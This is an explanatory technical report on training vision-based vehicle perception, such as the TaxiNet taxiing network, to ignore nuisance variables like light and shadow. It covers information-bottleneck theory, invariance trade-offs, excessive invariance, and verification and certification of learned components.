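# Training perception to ignore nuisance variables, and verifying it for safety-critical vehicles

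## What a nuisance variable is and what a perception component must do

A perception component is the part of an automated vehicle that turns sensor data into the few quantities the vehicle acts on. It is often a neural network, a program trained by adjusting many numerical parameters until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. The component's input is much larger than its output. A colour image of 240 by 320 pixels holds 230,400 numbers, while a steering controller may need only one or two, such as the distance from the vehicle to the centre of its lane.

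Most of what is in the image has no bearing on that distance. The angle of the sun, the vehicle's own shadow, water on the surface and dirt on the lens all change the pixels without indicating where the vehicle is. Researchers call these nuisance variables. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for a landing aircraft, calling runway edges and threshold markings "content" and haze, lighting and colour "style".

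A network that retains nuisance information may come to depend on it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a bear-versus-dog classifier that relied on snow in the background, which works only when the bears are pictured in snow. A vehicle's position estimator has the equivalent fault if its estimate shifts when the sun comes out.

### A network that follows a centreline

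TaxiNet, a much-studied example, is an experimental system for steering an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. Boeing developed it for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A camera on the right wing faces forward. A neural network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. A camera-based lane-keeping system in a car has the same structure. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), which treats a similar system, uses negative offsets for left of the centreline and positive offsets for right. Below, x denotes the image, y the offset and n the nuisance variables.

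Boeing required TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested an early version in a flight simulator, varying the starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Because some runs began up to 8 metres off the line, the aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Of more than 4,000 random runs, 55.2% met the requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

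Some of the causes were nuisance variables. The system failed consistently in the dim light of early morning. On cloudless afternoons its performance fluctuated because the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it as the day goes on. When the team repeated the runs with the simulator's shadows switched off, the fluctuations disappeared. The team then reran the failing cases, giving the controller the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run met the requirement, so the fault lay in perception and not in the steering.

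Retraining on the same number of images, from a wider mix of conditions, raised the success rate to 82% and cut runway departures to 3.9%. It also removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. This general retraining did not fix the failure about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and obscures the painted markings. That failure differs from the dependence on time of day and cloud because the image there is missing some of the evidence about the offset.

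### Counting what a code keeps

The first part of such a network, the encoder, computes an internal code z, which is a representation of the image x. A later part turns z into the estimate. The designer must decide what information z should hold, and information theory gives a way to measure how much it holds.

The entropy H(y) of a variable y measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. In general, H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible values of y. The conditional entropy H(y|x) is the average uncertainty about y that remains once x is known. The mutual information, I(x;y) = H(y) − H(y|x), is the average number of bits by which knowing x reduces uncertainty about y. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

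*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses these quantities to define the everyday words exactly. A nuisance for the task y is a variable n that affects the image and has I(y;n) = 0. A representation z is sufficient when I(z;y) = I(x;y), which means it keeps all the information the image contains about the offset. No representation can contain more, because processing an image cannot add information about y (the data processing inequality). A sufficient representation is minimal when I(z;x) is as small as sufficiency allows. A representation z is invariant to n when I(z;n) = 0.

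A simplified taxiway example shows how the definitions work together. Let y be a fair bit for the side of the line, left or right. Let n be one of four equally likely light conditions (morning, noon, afternoon or dusk), independent of y. Let the image be the pair x = (y, n). The eight possible images are equally likely, so x holds three bits, one about the side of the line and two about the light.

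| Code | I(z;x) | I(z;y) | I(z;n) | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = x, the whole image | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | sufficient only |
| z = y, the side of the line | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | sufficient, minimal, invariant |
| z = constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | invariant only |

Passing on the whole image loses nothing, but it keeps two bits of information about the light, which could cause errors in the rest of the network. The constant code is perfectly invariant to the light, but it also discards all information about the line, so an aircraft could not steer by it. Invariance is therefore useful only if the code is also sufficient. Here the minimal sufficient code is also invariant, which is an instance of the theorem behind information-bottleneck training.

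Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, call a code invariant if it is uninformative about the nuisance, which is a weaker condition than staying constant as the nuisance changes. Suppose noon and afternoon are bright, and morning and dusk are dim. Let z be 1 if the aircraft is left of the line in bright light or right of it in dim light, and 0 otherwise. Because left and right are equally likely, z carries no information about the light, so I(z;n) = 0. Yet if the aircraft stays still while the light goes from bright to dim, z flips. This code is also useless for steering, since I(z;y) = 0. Requiring sufficiency as well rules out such flips in this toy case, because any code that determines the side of the line, adds no randomness of its own and has I(z;n) = 0 must take the same value in every light for a given side.

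The definition of a nuisance compares n with y alone, without conditioning on the image x. Achille and Soatto consider the condition I(y;n|x) = 0, which requires only that n add no information about the offset y once the image is known, and reject it as too weak. If the image already determines the offset, every variable meets this condition, so in the toy case even y itself would count as a nuisance.

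### When a nuisance hides the line

A variable that is independent of the offset can still do harm. Suppose the low sun at dusk blinds the camera, so that the image shows only glare. The light is still a nuisance, because it is independent of the side of the line. But I(x;y) falls from 1 bit to 0.75 bits, because a quarter of the images no longer show the line.

The minimal sufficient code now needs three values: left, right and "cannot tell". Since "cannot tell" occurs only at dusk, this code holds about 0.81 bits of information about the light, the least that any sufficient code can hold. Achille and Soatto call such a representation maximally insensitive to the nuisance, though it is not invariant. Replacing "cannot tell" with a coin flip between left and right would reduce I(z;n) to zero, but the information about the side would drop to about 0.46 bits, and the controller would have no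 signal that it was steering on guesses.

*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one fatal, that involved Tesla's camera-only driver assistance. The regulator is concerned about glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired visibility, or did not alert the driver to it, until immediately before the crash. A perception component must ignore the sun and, separately, detect when the sun has blinded the camera.

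### Every image as task plus nuisance

In the toy case the image was a pair by construction. Achille and Soatto prove a similar result for any joint distribution of images x and a discrete task variable y. There is always a random variable n, independent of y, and a fixed function f such that x = f(y, n). A real vehicle's offset is continuous, but engineers can make it discrete by dividing it into ranges. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which also studies centreline tracking, uses five ranges for the offset and three for the heading.

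The proof constructs n and f. Each image is a list of numbers, which can be encoded without loss as a single real number, its label. For each offset y, we order the images that can occur at that offset by label. We then draw n uniformly between 0 and 1, and let f(y, n) be the image at that percentile of the ordering for y. We draw n the same way for every offset, so n is independent of y, and the images occur with the right frequencies.

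The theorem does not guarantee that n is a variable anyone can name. In the toy case, we could list the light conditions as morning, noon, afternoon, dusk for aircraft on the left and as noon, dusk, morning, afternoon for aircraft on the right, then define n as the position on the list for that side. This n satisfies the theorem because it is independent of the side, and n and the side together recover the image. But position one means morning on the left and noon on the right. No instrument measures such a variable, and no engineer could write a requirement about it.

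Engineers work with nuisance variables that somebody thought of and could measure or simulate, such as sun angle or rain. Fremont and colleagues, for example, searched over six parameters. The theorem's n also includes everything else that alters the image, so a network can be invariant to every variable on a list and still respond to one that is missing from it. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found one such variable by searching for starting positions that lead to failure when an aircraft taxis. In one case the network mistook a runway marking for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway.

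### Operating conditions, requirements and approval

All these quantities depend on how often each condition occurs, so someone has to specify which conditions count. For road vehicles, that specification is the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines it, following the industry standard SAE J3016, as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions may include limits on weather, place and time of day. In aviation, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its learned part.

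The scenario that Fremont and colleagues wrote for TaxiNet illustrates such a domain. It covers 6 am to 6 pm, six types of cloud from clear to stormy, rain where the clouds allow it, and a start within 8 metres and 30 degrees of the centreline. Within those limits, the light is a nuisance variable that the network must tolerate. At night, which is outside them, the vehicle should stop relying on the network. In *Defining the operating environment*, the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle operates safely inside its stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Detecting this is also a perception problem, and the National Academies point out that a detector that relies on machine learning will make errors too.

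Verification means showing that a component meets its written requirements, by proof, analysis or test. Validation means showing that the system is fit for its purpose, including whether those requirements were the right ones. The TaxiNet runs were verification because they tested against a written figure of 1.5 metres. Testing against that figure cannot show whether it is tight enough for a given taxiway and wingspan, which is a question for validation.

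Certification is the formal acceptance that a product meets the rules for its use. A regulator usually grants it, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, as meeting the federal safety standards, and began commercial deployment in Austin on 3 September 2026. The regulator opened an audit of that certification the same day. The United Nations (2026) has circulated a draft regulation on automated driving under which an authority, rather than the manufacturer, would approve the vehicle.

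Learned perception is hard to verify under rules developed for hand-coded software, where an engineer writes down what each piece of a program must do and a reviewer can trace the code back to that statement. Nobody can define, in terms of pixels, which images correspond to the aircraft being two metres left of the line. The National Academies conclude that for a learned component the training examples are the specification, and that this specification will always be incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. The network's individual parameters also do not correspond to requirements that a reviewer could check. In practice, developers rely instead on testing with images held out from training. Valentin and colleagues object that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, already treats testing as only one part of verification, since tests cannot show the absence of errors.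 A network can also score well on a test without having learned to find the line, by exploiting an accident of the data such as the light at the hour of the test runs.

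## Deciding which variables may be discarded

A designer has to decide which variables a network may ignore before training it to ignore them. This applies to lighting, rain, shadows, tyre marks and anything else that alters the image. Designers usually start with the operational design domain because it already lists the conditions in which the vehicle must work.

### From operating conditions to a list

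For road vehicles, the international standards body ISO (2023) sorts operating conditions into scenery (lanes, junctions, the road surface), environmental conditions (rainfall, airborne particles, illumination) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). BSI withdrew an older British list, *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), in March 2025, and the new *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* is a guide to applying the ISO standard.

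For aircraft, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* adds a group for influences from the rest of the system, where a camera's exposure setting would belong. Each attribute has a row in a table that records its range, whether the domain includes or excludes it, how its values should be distributed in service, and, where possible, which sensor supplies it. The framework assumes that an attribute missing from the table has no effect and requires the developer to validate that assumption.

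The assumption is strong, because ISO accepts that no practical domain definition covers everything a vehicle will meet. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that camera settings and image processing leave identifiable traces in the representations of many general-purpose vision networks. A change of camera can therefore act as a nuisance variable that a table of weather conditions would omit.

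Testing a long list of variables takes many scenarios. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles over three levels each and combined them with four types of adversarial condition, which made 972 scenarios. Ten variables at three levels each would make 59,049, even without the adversarial conditions.

The domain also includes both nuisances and the quantities the network must estimate. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for camera-based landing, specifies aircraft positions from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold and within 3 degrees to either side. It lists time of day and weather as further factors to specify. The network must estimate the position while ignoring the time of day.

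### Sorting the list by output

Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the output. Light fog does not change how far a car is from the centre of its lane, so the offset estimate should not depend on it, but the speed controller must take it into account. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 72 km/h, not counting reaction time, so 72 km/h is too fast if fog cuts visibility to 40 metres.

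| Variable | For the offset | Needed elsewhere for |
|---|---|---|
| Where the painted line appears in the picture | relevant | |
| Sun angle, the vehicle's own shadow | irrelevant | |
| Light fog | irrelevant | choosing speed |
| Water on the surface | irrelevant | braking distance |
| Another vehicle ahead | irrelevant | avoiding a collision |
| Heading | irrelevant | steering |
| Glare or snow that hides the line | relevant to whether an estimate is possible | slowing down or stopping |

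A variable is "irrelevant" here if the offset code need not keep it, though the encoder may still have to use it. For example, turning the aircraft a few degrees moves the line across the picture much as a sideways shift does, so the encoder must determine the heading to correct for it, and can then leave it out of the offset code.

If one encoder serves the whole vehicle, removing information about fog from its entire code would leave the speed controller without that information. The designer should require invariance to fog only in the part of the code used to estimate the offset.

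Some domains exclude fog. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) restricts its runway detector to clear daylight without adverse weather. Fog is then outside the domain, and a runtime monitor has to detect it.

### When a nuisance is correlated with the offset

By definition, a nuisance has I(y;n) = 0. Real data often violate this. Let y again be a fair bit for the side of the line, and let the light n be either bright or dim. Suppose 90% of the left-of-line images are bright and 90% of the right-of-line images are dim. Once we know the side, the remaining uncertainty about the light is

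H(n|y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so I(y;n) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Strictly speaking, the light is no longer a nuisance, though an engineer would still want the estimate to ignore it.

Any code that determines the side also reveals whatever the side reveals about the light, so I(z;n) is at least 0.53 bits for every such code, including the ideal one, z = y. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) prove that the minimum is exactly I(y;n) in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*.

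They also calculate the cost of insisting on I(z;n) = 0. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of being left of the line in bright light and in dim light, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An invariant code can keep at most

H(y) − Δ·H(n) = 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 bits

about the side. One code that reaches this limit reports the side for every image that breaks the usual pattern (left and dim, or right and bright) and for one in nine of the images that follow it. For the rest it reports a blank. In bright light it reports left 10% of the time, right 10% and blank 80%, and the figures in dim light are the same, so the code contains no information about the light.

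| Code | I(z;y) | I(z;n) | Side guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side, z = y | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 100% |
| The light, z = n | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 90% |
| Mostly blank | 0.2 bits | 0 | 60% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A network that never looks at the line and reads only the light scores 90% here, far above the best invariant code.

These results assume that y and n each take two values and that the image determines both exactly. They describe the best possible code given unlimited data, so no training method can do better. When the image is noisy, any error from invariance adds to the error that the noise already causes. Randomly switching between the mostly blank code and z = y achieves any trade-off on the straight line between them. Zhao and colleagues do not show that these trade-offs are the best achievable.

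For a continuous offset y, they measure squared error and call a code invariant if it does not help to predict the average value of n. If ρ is the correlation between y and n, an invariant code leaves a root-mean-square error of at least |ρ| times the standard deviation of the offset. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the error is at least 0.8 metres for a correlation of 0.8, which is a large share of TaxiNet's 1.5-metre allowance, and at least 0.1 metres for a correlation of 0.1. These bounds assume that y and n are both linear functions of some possibly infinite set of image features, and they are exact if those features follow a Gaussian distribution.

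*On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2022) gives not only bounds but a formula for an encoder that nearly achieves the best trade-off. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' method, this one can handle a continuous nuisance, such as an offset, alongside a categorical one, such as cloud type. But it restricts the encoder to kernel functions, a flexible family built from similarities to the training examples, and it assumes that low-dimensional projections of the data are roughly normal. If they are not, the method detects only whether the average value of the code shifts with the nuisance. The formula can serve as a benchmark for a deep network on a taxiway, but it does not provide a guarantee for that network.

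### Correlations that last and correlations that do not

All these losses depend on how y and n occur together, which may differ between the training data and service. Suppose the 90% agreement arose because the recording crew happened to drive left of the line in bright light and right of it in dim light. In service the aircraft drifts either way in any light, so I(y;n) = 0 and the code z = y is both sufficient and invariant. But a designer who enforced I(z;n) = 0 on the recorded images would still destroy 0.8 bits of information about the side. The designer first needs to correct the data by recording the missing combinations or giving the rare ones more weight.

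Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, call such accidental signals shortcuts and trace many of them to biased data collection. They argue that a robust representation should keep every signal correlated with y, so that losing one in deployment does less damage. This prevents an easier cue from crowding out the line, but it also leaves the accidental cue in the representation, where a later layer can use it.

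A correlation will persist if its cause also operates in service. Fog is more likely in the morning and evening, when the sun is low, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out. For a network that estimates visibility, the sun's height is therefore correlated with the right answer for a physical reason. TaxiNet's controller creates another lasting correlation, between heading and offset, because it turns the aircraft right when the aircraft is left of the line.

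Even a lasting correlation is a poor basis for an estimate. If the network inferred the offset from the heading, it would fail when a gust put the aircraft left of the line and pointing left, which is when correct steering matters most. A better requirement is I(z;n|y) = 0, meaning that among images with the same offset, the code contains no information about the nuisance. The code z = y meets this requirement whether or not the correlation lasts, while z = n fails it by 0.47 bits in the example.

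TaxiNet's network appears to fail this condition for light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) split Boeing's images into a bright set and a dark set and found that the errors in the two sets differed markedly in frequency and kind.

### Ignoring too much

A network can also ignore changes that alter the right answer, such as the painted line moving a metre across the picture. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named this fault excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* and built a classifier that exposes it. Their network can be run backwards to rebuild an image exactly from its code. Only 1,000 numbers in that code, one for each category in the ImageNet photo collection, decide the classification.

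Researchers split a network's output into the part that determines its class probabilities and the rest. They combined the first part from one photo with the rest from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second photo, yet the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet18, a standard network. A search also found pictures of this kind for ResNet152, which cannot be run backwards.

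Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which rewards a code for predicting the label but not for keeping a second cue once one is enough. To test this, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose location identified the digit. A standard network made no errors in training, but its error rate was 73.8% when the pixel was removed. When background textures identified the digit in training but were shuffled for the test, the error rate was 87.8%.

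The remedy is to train a second classifier to read the digit from the unused part of the code, and to train the encoder to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the digit into the part used for classification. In the invertible network, it reduced errors from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test, which is still far too high for use on a taxiway.

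A badly chosen safety requirement can also cause excessive invariance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, its answer would stay correct even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee assumed that such changes never alter the digit, but the team found some that do. They had 40 people label the edited images. The classifier's answers matched people's labels on 63% of 100 automatically edited images and on 12% of the images that a researcher had edited by hand.

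The proof was correct, but it proved the wrong property. A worn centreline may differ from the surrounding tarmac by less than 0.4, so a network with the same guarantee would have to give the same estimate if someone painted out the line and redrew it a metre away. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no simple choice of distance measure avoids the problem in general, because a measure that always places images with the same answer closer together than images with different answers is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained to resist large pixel changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

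Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) later confirmed the fault and partly reduced it in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. Training a digit network to resist small pixel changes lowered its accuracy from 80.0% to 57.9% on digits that people had deliberately altered. Training on both kinds of example at once gave 79% accuracy on the pixel changes and 71% on the altered digits. They also found that the automatic method for labelling altered digits was unreliable, so they used human labels instead.

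In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) showed that the fault extends to ordinary photographs and newer network designs. They changed a photo of a goose step by step towards a photo of a terrier, choosing changes that barely affected the network's confidence. The final picture looked like a terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence.

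The problem persists in models that combine vision and language. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found that errors cluster on images where blurring barely changes the answer, and that different models tend to share these weak spots. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) studied models that read charts. Checking whether an answer stays the same when the chart's drawing style changes caught none of one group of confident errors, because the models gave the same wrong answers in every style. A check based on edits that should change the answer caught 53.6% of them.

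### A procedure for the taxiway

The aircraft's own shadow, which disrupted the early TaxiNet, is a useful variable to take through the decision.

1. **Fix the output and the domain.** The output is the offset in metres, and the domain is daylight, so shadows will occur.
2. **Hold the aircraft still and change the variable.** The right answer stays the same as the shadow moves, so the offset code may drop it. If the right answer changed, the code would have to keep the variable.
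3. **Look for other users.** Nothing else in the vehicle needs the shadow. Fog passes the previous step too, but the speed controller needs it, so fog must reach that controller by another route.
4. **Check for correlation with the offset, and find its cause.** If most of the afternoon recordings start left of the line, shadow and offset are correlated only in the data, and the team should record more runs before training. If the cause will also operate in service, as with heading, the team should require invariance only among images with the same offset.
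5. **Ask whether the variable can hide the line.** A deep shadow across faded paint can. The code must then keep enough to report that it cannot tell.
6. **Write down what must change the estimate.** Moving the shadow should leave the estimate alone, and moving the aircraft one metre sideways should change it by one metre. No permitted change to the image may be large enough to imitate that metre.

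## Training with an information bottleneck

Information-bottleneck training does not need a list of nuisance variables, unlike the procedure for the shadow, which deals with one listed variable at a time. The training objective rewards the encoder for predicting the offset and penalizes it for every bit the code keeps about the image, whatever that bit describes. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the method in 1999, and Achille and Soatto later proved how it affects the encoding of nuisance variables.

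### The objective

Training adjusts the encoder to minimise

L = H(y|z) + β I(z;x).

The first term falls as the code z becomes better at predicting the offset y. The second term is the information z contains about the image x, multiplied by a weight β that the designer sets. Some papers put β on the other term or rearrange the formula, and *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) compares the variants. In this report, a larger β always means more compression.

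The toy taxiway example has one bit about the side of the line and two about the light. The three codes score as follows.

| Code | Uncertainty left about the side | Bits kept about the image | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 0 | 3 | 3β |
| The side of the line | 0 | 1 | β |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For any β between 0 and 1, the code that keeps only the side has the lowest score. Above 1, the penalty for keeping a bit is larger than the resulting reduction in prediction loss, so the constant code has the lowest score. At β = 0, which is ordinary training, keeping the whole image gives the same score as keeping only the side, so the score doesn't favor discarding the light.

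### From compression to invariance

The toy result is an instance of a general bound that Achille and Soatto proved:

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The right-hand side is the number of bits the code contains about the image minus the number of bits the image contains about the offset. The code cannot contain more information than this about a nuisance n. The proof assumes that n is independent of y, that z is sufficient, and that the encoder receives y and n only through the image.

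1. By the data processing inequality, I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x).
2. Joint information splits into two parts (the chain rule): I(z;y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n). Substituting this into step 1 gives I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(z;y|n).
3. By definition, I(z;y|n) = H(y|n) − H(y|z,n). Because y and n are independent, H(y|n) = H(y), so I(z;y|n) = H(y) − H(y|z,n).
4. Learning n as well as z cannot increase the average uncertainty about y, so H(y|z,n) ≤ H(y|z). Therefore I(z;y|n) ≥ H(y) − H(y|z) = I(z;y).
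5. Because z is sufficient, I(z;y) = I(x;y). Putting steps 2, 4 and 5 together gives the bound.

Both marked assumptions are necessary. A code that records only the light is not sufficient. It holds two bits about the image and two about the nuisance, but the bound would allow only 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the nuisance. In *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, Achille and Soatto state the bound for any representation, but this code is a counterexample, so the version with the sufficiency condition is the one to use.

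The light and the side are not independent in the earlier example, where they agree 90% of the time. The ideal code z = y contains one bit of information about the image, and the image contains one bit about the side. The bound would therefore allow the code no information about the light, but the code contains 0.53 bits.

A related bound covers correlated variables. Among images with the same offset, n still reaches the code only through the image, so I(z;n|y) ≤ I(z;x|y). The right-hand side equals I(z;x) − I(z;y), which gives

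I(z;n|y) ≤ I(z;x) − I(z;y).

This version does not require independence or sufficiency. It limits the quantity that matters when a correlation will persist once the vehicle is in service, as the correlation between heading and offset does.

### Nuisances that nobody listed

The nuisance n does not appear on the right-hand side of Achille and Soatto's bound, so one calculation covers every nuisance. If a sufficient code holds 12 bits about the image and the image holds 3 bits about the offset, the code holds at most 9 bits about any one nuisance, whether it is the sun, tyre marks or a smear on the lens that no engineer thought of. The same limit applies to all of them together, provided that together they are independent of the offset. If compression reduces this 9-bit surplus to zero, the code holds no information about any of them.

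Achille and Soatto also prove a converse. For the nuisance constructed in their earlier theorem, the bound is exact apart from a gap of at most H(y|x), which is zero when the image determines the offset. Under these conditions, a sufficient code is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal.

All these quantities describe the distribution of the training images, so a bottleneck can remove unlisted nuisances only if they vary in those images. If every recording took place at noon, for example, the light never varied, and any code holds zero bits about it. The bottleneck then does not penalize the encoder for responding to light, and the estimate may shift at dusk.

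It also cannot distinguish a perfect shortcut from the intended cue. If every left-of-line image is bright and every right-of-line image is dim, a code based only on brightness is sufficient and minimal, and scores the same as one based on the line. Compression may make this worse, because once brightness predicts the side, keeping the line as a second cue adds to the compression penalty. By contrast, Jeong and colleagues advise keeping every signal that correlates with y.

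### The version that engineers train

Computing I(z;x) exactly requires the distribution of codes averaged over every possible image. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces both terms of the objective with upper bounds that a neural network can minimise.

1. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each component of the code, instead of a single value.
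2. The program draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) and sets z = μ + σε. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, training can still calculate how changing the network's parameters would change z.
3. A second network, the decoder, predicts y from z. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. For an offset in metres and a Gaussian prediction of fixed width, this amounts to squared error.
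4. The program adds β times a penalty for how far the encoder's Gaussian lies from a fixed reference, usually the standard Gaussian.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For one component it is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

With a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.82 nats, or about 1.18 bits. A nat is the unit of information measured with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

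| Mean | Variance | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.31 |

A component that outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every image incurs no penalty and carries no information. To carry information, the encoder has to move the mean away from 0 or reduce the variance, and both increase the penalty.

An offset estimate needs only a few bits, so nearly all of the image's content is unnecessary for it. If offsets follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 metres, each bit can at best halve the typical error, so reducing the error to 0.1 metres takes at least log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

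The average penalty is at least I(z;x), and the average prediction loss is at least H(y|z). An engineer who divides the offset into ranges can therefore add the two averages and subtract H(y) to get an upper limit on nuisance information. This follows from the bound for correlated variables and doesn't require measuring any nuisance. The limit may be far above the true value, and estimating it from a sample of images introduces sampling error.

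### Noise and narrow layers

In *Information Dropout* (2016), Achille and Soatto reach a similar objective in a different way. Ordinary dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Information dropout instead multiplies the code by random noise, and the network learns how much noise to apply for each image. The network can then obscure components of the code that do not help with the task and preserve the useful ones.

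A layer's design can also restrict information. Achille and Soatto show that if a layer z₁ feeds a later layer z₂ that is still sufficient, then I(z₂;n) ≤ I(z₁;z₂) − I(x;y), so noise or a narrow connection between the layers limits what z₂ can hold about any nuisance n. For the same reason, stacking layers can only reduce nuisance information, as long as the last layer remains sufficient. Sufficiency is harder to maintain in deeper networks, and layers can lose needed information. The late layers of one Audi network, for example, had lost information about traffic. The argument also fails when connections skip layers, though it still holds from one block of layers to the next.

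Making a layer narrow only weakly limits, by itself, how much information it can carry. A layer of eight 32-bit numbers can store up to 256 bits, about sixty times the number needed for an offset estimate accurate to 0.1 metres.

Achille and Soatto also add noise to the network's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, and penalise the information that the weights hold about the training data. They prove that this limits the information in the code too. They trained one network to recognise 40 attributes of faces and a second to reconstruct each photograph from the code. As the penalty increased, the reconstructed faces kept their hair colour, sex and expression, but the backgrounds and hairstyles differed more from the originals. The pictures illustrate the theory but don't measure invariance, because the second network may generate a false background even when the code describes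 the real one.

### Choosing β

Designers train the network at many values of β and compare the results. Alemi and colleagues did this for handwritten digits with a 256-component code. At β = 0.001 the test error was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck and 1.34% with ordinary dropout.

With too little compression, the encoder shrank its noise towards zero and the network became almost deterministic. It made more errors on new digits than on the training set, a sign that it had memorised details. The error rate rose sharply at about β = 0.01, where compression left the code with less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. In plots of a two-component version, the regions for different digits spread and overlapped as compression increased, then collapsed into one.

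The best results came when the penalty was between roughly 10 and 100 bits. The digit accounts for at most 3.3 of those bits, so the bound still allows about 7 to 97 bits of nuisance information. A β that gives the best accuracy on familiar data therefore does not guarantee invariance. A designer who wants invariance should raise β further, until task accuracy begins to fall.

Alemi and colleagues suggest a possible way to choose β without separate validation data. Averaging the predictions from 12 random codes per image improved accuracy at intermediate values of β, and the best setting was roughly where this improvement disappeared. They did not test this idea extensively.

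Accuracy can change abruptly as β varies. In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, Wu and Fischer (2020) trained networks on small photographs in ten categories, with 20% of the labels deliberately corrupted. Accuracy rose in jumps as they relaxed the compression.

According to their theory, each jump occurs when the code begins to capture a new part of the task. Let ρ be the strongest correlation between any function of the image and any function of the answer that the code does not already capture. The next part enters the code when β falls below ρ². (Wu and Fischer put the weight on the prediction term, so their β is the inverse of the one used here.) In a test with four digits and noisy labels, the network learned the digits in order of label noise, cleanest first, though it learned one of them earlier than the theory predicted. For the photographs,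 the theory predicted nine jumps, which matched many of the visible jumps but seemed to miss some later ones.

On a taxiway, as β rises, the network should first stop distinguishing the offsets that are hardest to tell apart in the image, such as those that put the line near the edge of the picture. If those offsets are rare, the average error will hardly change, so designers should check the error for each range of offsets at every β they try.

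When the image determines the answer exactly, every ρ equals 1 and all the jumps merge into one at β = 1. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proved that in this case every β between 0 and 1 has the same optimum, the code that copies y. In the paper's digit experiment, varying β produced only three kinds of code.

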